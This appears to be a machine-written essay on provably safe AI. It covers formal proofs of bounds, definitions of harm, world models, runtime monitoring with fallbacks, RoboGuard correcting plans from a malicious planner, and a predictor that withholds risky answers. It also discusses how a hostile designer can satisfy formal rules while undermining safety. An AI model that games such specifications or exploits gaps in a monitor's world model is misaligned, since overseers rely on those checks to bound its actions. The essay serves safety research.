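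Omohundro had a good answer to the demand for a full simulation. A proof can show that a system stays within certain limits without predicting its behavior in detail, as with the chess program that makes only legal moves. If a mass on a spring of stiffness k has total energy E, the energy stored in the spring at displacement x, ½kx², can't exceed E. So the mass never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, and we can prove this without calculating its path. The proof relies on the total energy staying constant, so it no longer applies if someone pushes the mass.

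Physics also has no law that defines harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a definition in an appendix to their paper. Each outcome gets a score between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default score for what is normally expected. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome that scores below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a drone delivers a defibrillator in eight minutes and the patient survives with lasting damage, an outcome scored at 0.6. A faster route would have allowed a full recovery, scored at 0.95. The drone did no harm if the default is what happens to patients without a drone, say 0.3, but it did harm the patient if the default is what usually happens when help arrives promptly, say 0.9. The physical facts are the same in both cases, so someone has to choose the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only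 a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete if harm is defined by something outside the specification. Young uses mutual information, the measure that Wentworth praised, and claims that a specification always contains less information about harm than someone would need to remove all uncertainty about it. But the information can also be exactly enough, so the conclusion depends on assuming that the specification leaves some cases open. That assumption is plausible for "harm" in general.

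But a specification can be incomplete in this sense and still prevent all harm. Suppose exactly one of 100 equally likely flights would hurt somebody, and a cautious rule grounds ten flights, including that one. The uncertainty about whether a flight is harmful is 0.081 bits, and knowing whether the rule grounds the flight removes only 0.034 of them. Yet no harmful flight takes off. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative specifications of this kind, which are sufficient for safety without being necessary. Someone still has to know enough about harm to be sure that the harmful flight is among the ten, and passengers on the other nine may object. (The same problem affects software. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, cites a study in which blocking unsafe actions also stopped AI agents from finishing their tasks.)

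### Bridges

Omohundro also compared AI safety to bridge building. Engineers have precise rules, tables of material properties and a good idea of when their models apply, and most bridges stand for a very long time. The rules could be translated into Lean, so that an AI designing a bridge would have to prove that its design followed them.

A critic answered that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could easily design one that followed all the rules. The rules work because the people using them are trying to build a good bridge. When the designer is hostile, the rules are only a proxy for safety, and a proof would show only that the design followed them. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that people therefore needed formal models of every kind of attack.

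The discussion turned to the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. Six people died. Omohundro asked whether better-verified designs could have prevented it. One participant pointed out that the answer depends on how much detail the model includes. In a circuit diagram, power supplies never fail, so proving that the ship keeps its power is trivial, but proving it in a model of every atom is hopeless. Between these extremes, engineers have to list the failures they want to consider, and the guarantee covers only those. Omohundro replied that nobody can rule out physical failures, but engineers can limit their probability and the damage they cause.

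Another participant doubted that anyone could specify the absence of some kinds of damage. Programmers can prove that their own software resists attack, because they know what it is supposed to do. Proving that the software will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server is much harder, because the model would have to include every server the software might contact. The drone's specification avoids this problem because it covers only the drone's position.

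### Has the problem only been moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software with random inputs, is thanked in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper but disagrees with much of it. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that the framework has not solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". An AI's designers have to show that the world model is accurate enough, instead of showing that the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

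Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that large neural networks are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The task can't safely be simplified by treating a computer's numbers as exact, because they are not. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for instance, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. Binary search failed in Java for a similar reason, despite Bentley's proof.

The charge that the problem has moved is correct, but the new problem can be easier. For the drone, we no longer have to show that an enormous neural network would never choose a bad route, only that the brakes, position sensor and map are good enough, which technicians know how to check. Moving the problem gains very little for a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless to people, because that proof needs an accurate model of human biology. Hatfield-Dodds compared requiring such a model to asking for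 a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that every plan for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption, such as one about brakes.

Their other answer, which is weaker, is that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose one that depends on predictable parts of the world, while a safety proof has to cover every action the AI might take. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read or audit.

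### Changing the model or changing the machine

When a machine behaves differently from its model, engineers can make the model more realistic or rebuild the machine to match it. They have done both with computer memory. Programmers treat a memory chip as a grid of ones and zeros that change only when a program writes to them. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until electrical interference flips nearby bits, and attackers have used this to steal cryptographic keys. A proof based on the simple model would not have revealed the danger, because that model assumes reading memory never changes it.

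Omohundro described both remedies. The better one is to design memory chips that provably behave like the simple model, which leaves existing proofs valid. But many existing chips don't behave that way, so he also suggested modelling the electrical effect, working out which access patterns cause it, and having AI rewrite programs to avoid them. This second remedy means redoing the proofs with a more complicated model.

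Researchers are trying to automate the first step of the second approach, which is to get a better model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that improve a predictive model as they act, while building a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by this kind of simplification. For the drone, improving the model would mean measuring how it brakes in different winds and replacing the single figure of 4 with a range for each wind. The new model would be more accurate, but measurements made in ordinary weather might not hold in a storm.

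Redesigning the machine can make the proof much simpler. If the drone's operator attached it to a 100-metre tether, anchored 150 metres from the zone, the proof would depend only on the anchor's position and the tether's length and strength, and no longer on the speed limit, the position sensor or the software. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, recommends physically enforced limits that hold whatever the software does. In this case, the limit would also prevent most deliveries, because the drone couldn't travel more than 100 metres from the anchor.

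Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring a machine while it runs and switching to a simple backup if sensor readings stop matching its world model. A self-driving car, for example, could pull over in conditions the model doesn't cover, so the error in the model would only cause a delay. This approach doesn't help if the sensors can't detect the error or detect it too late.

### Where the work stands

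One of the closest things to a working example is ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft, which predates both proposals. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of it in 2015, and the US aviation authorities have since put the system into use. Where the proof revealed possible problems, the researchers investigated further with simulations. The result is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that two aircraft will never collide, because the proof covers only part of the problem and assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults.

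*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guaranteed by design as a research area, but says that reliable simplifications of physical laws "remain challenging to construct" and that guarantees can cover just some parts of a system. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that by November 2026, researchers could translate navigation commands into formal logic for a robot's planner. RoboGuard uses a trusted language model to turn general safety rules into formal ones for the robot's surroundings, then corrects plans that break them, even if the planner is malicious. The survey finds small, stable requirements such as speed limits and forbidden zones easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction. If the trusted language model misunderstands a rule, the corrected plan will satisfy the wrong rule.

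Levine, writing for mathematicians in September 2026, imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities. Like some of the Lean code Buzzard checked, it proves a weaker statement than people wanted. Levine treats this as a fault in the definition of the task, separate from faults in training or testing, and has the engineers revise the definition after people have used the tool. They can safely find such a mistake through use because a weak inequality harms nobody.

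*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes that designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language instead of defining harm mathematically. An AI system then estimates the event's probability, allowing for several interpretations of the description. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of the event too much compared with staying silent. For example, if the odds are 1 to 1,000 when the system stays silent and the designers allow an increase of at most 10%, it withholds any answer that would raise them above 1.1 to 1,000. The paper says a mathematical definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Without one, the guarantee depends on how well the system understands the description and how accurate its estimates are.
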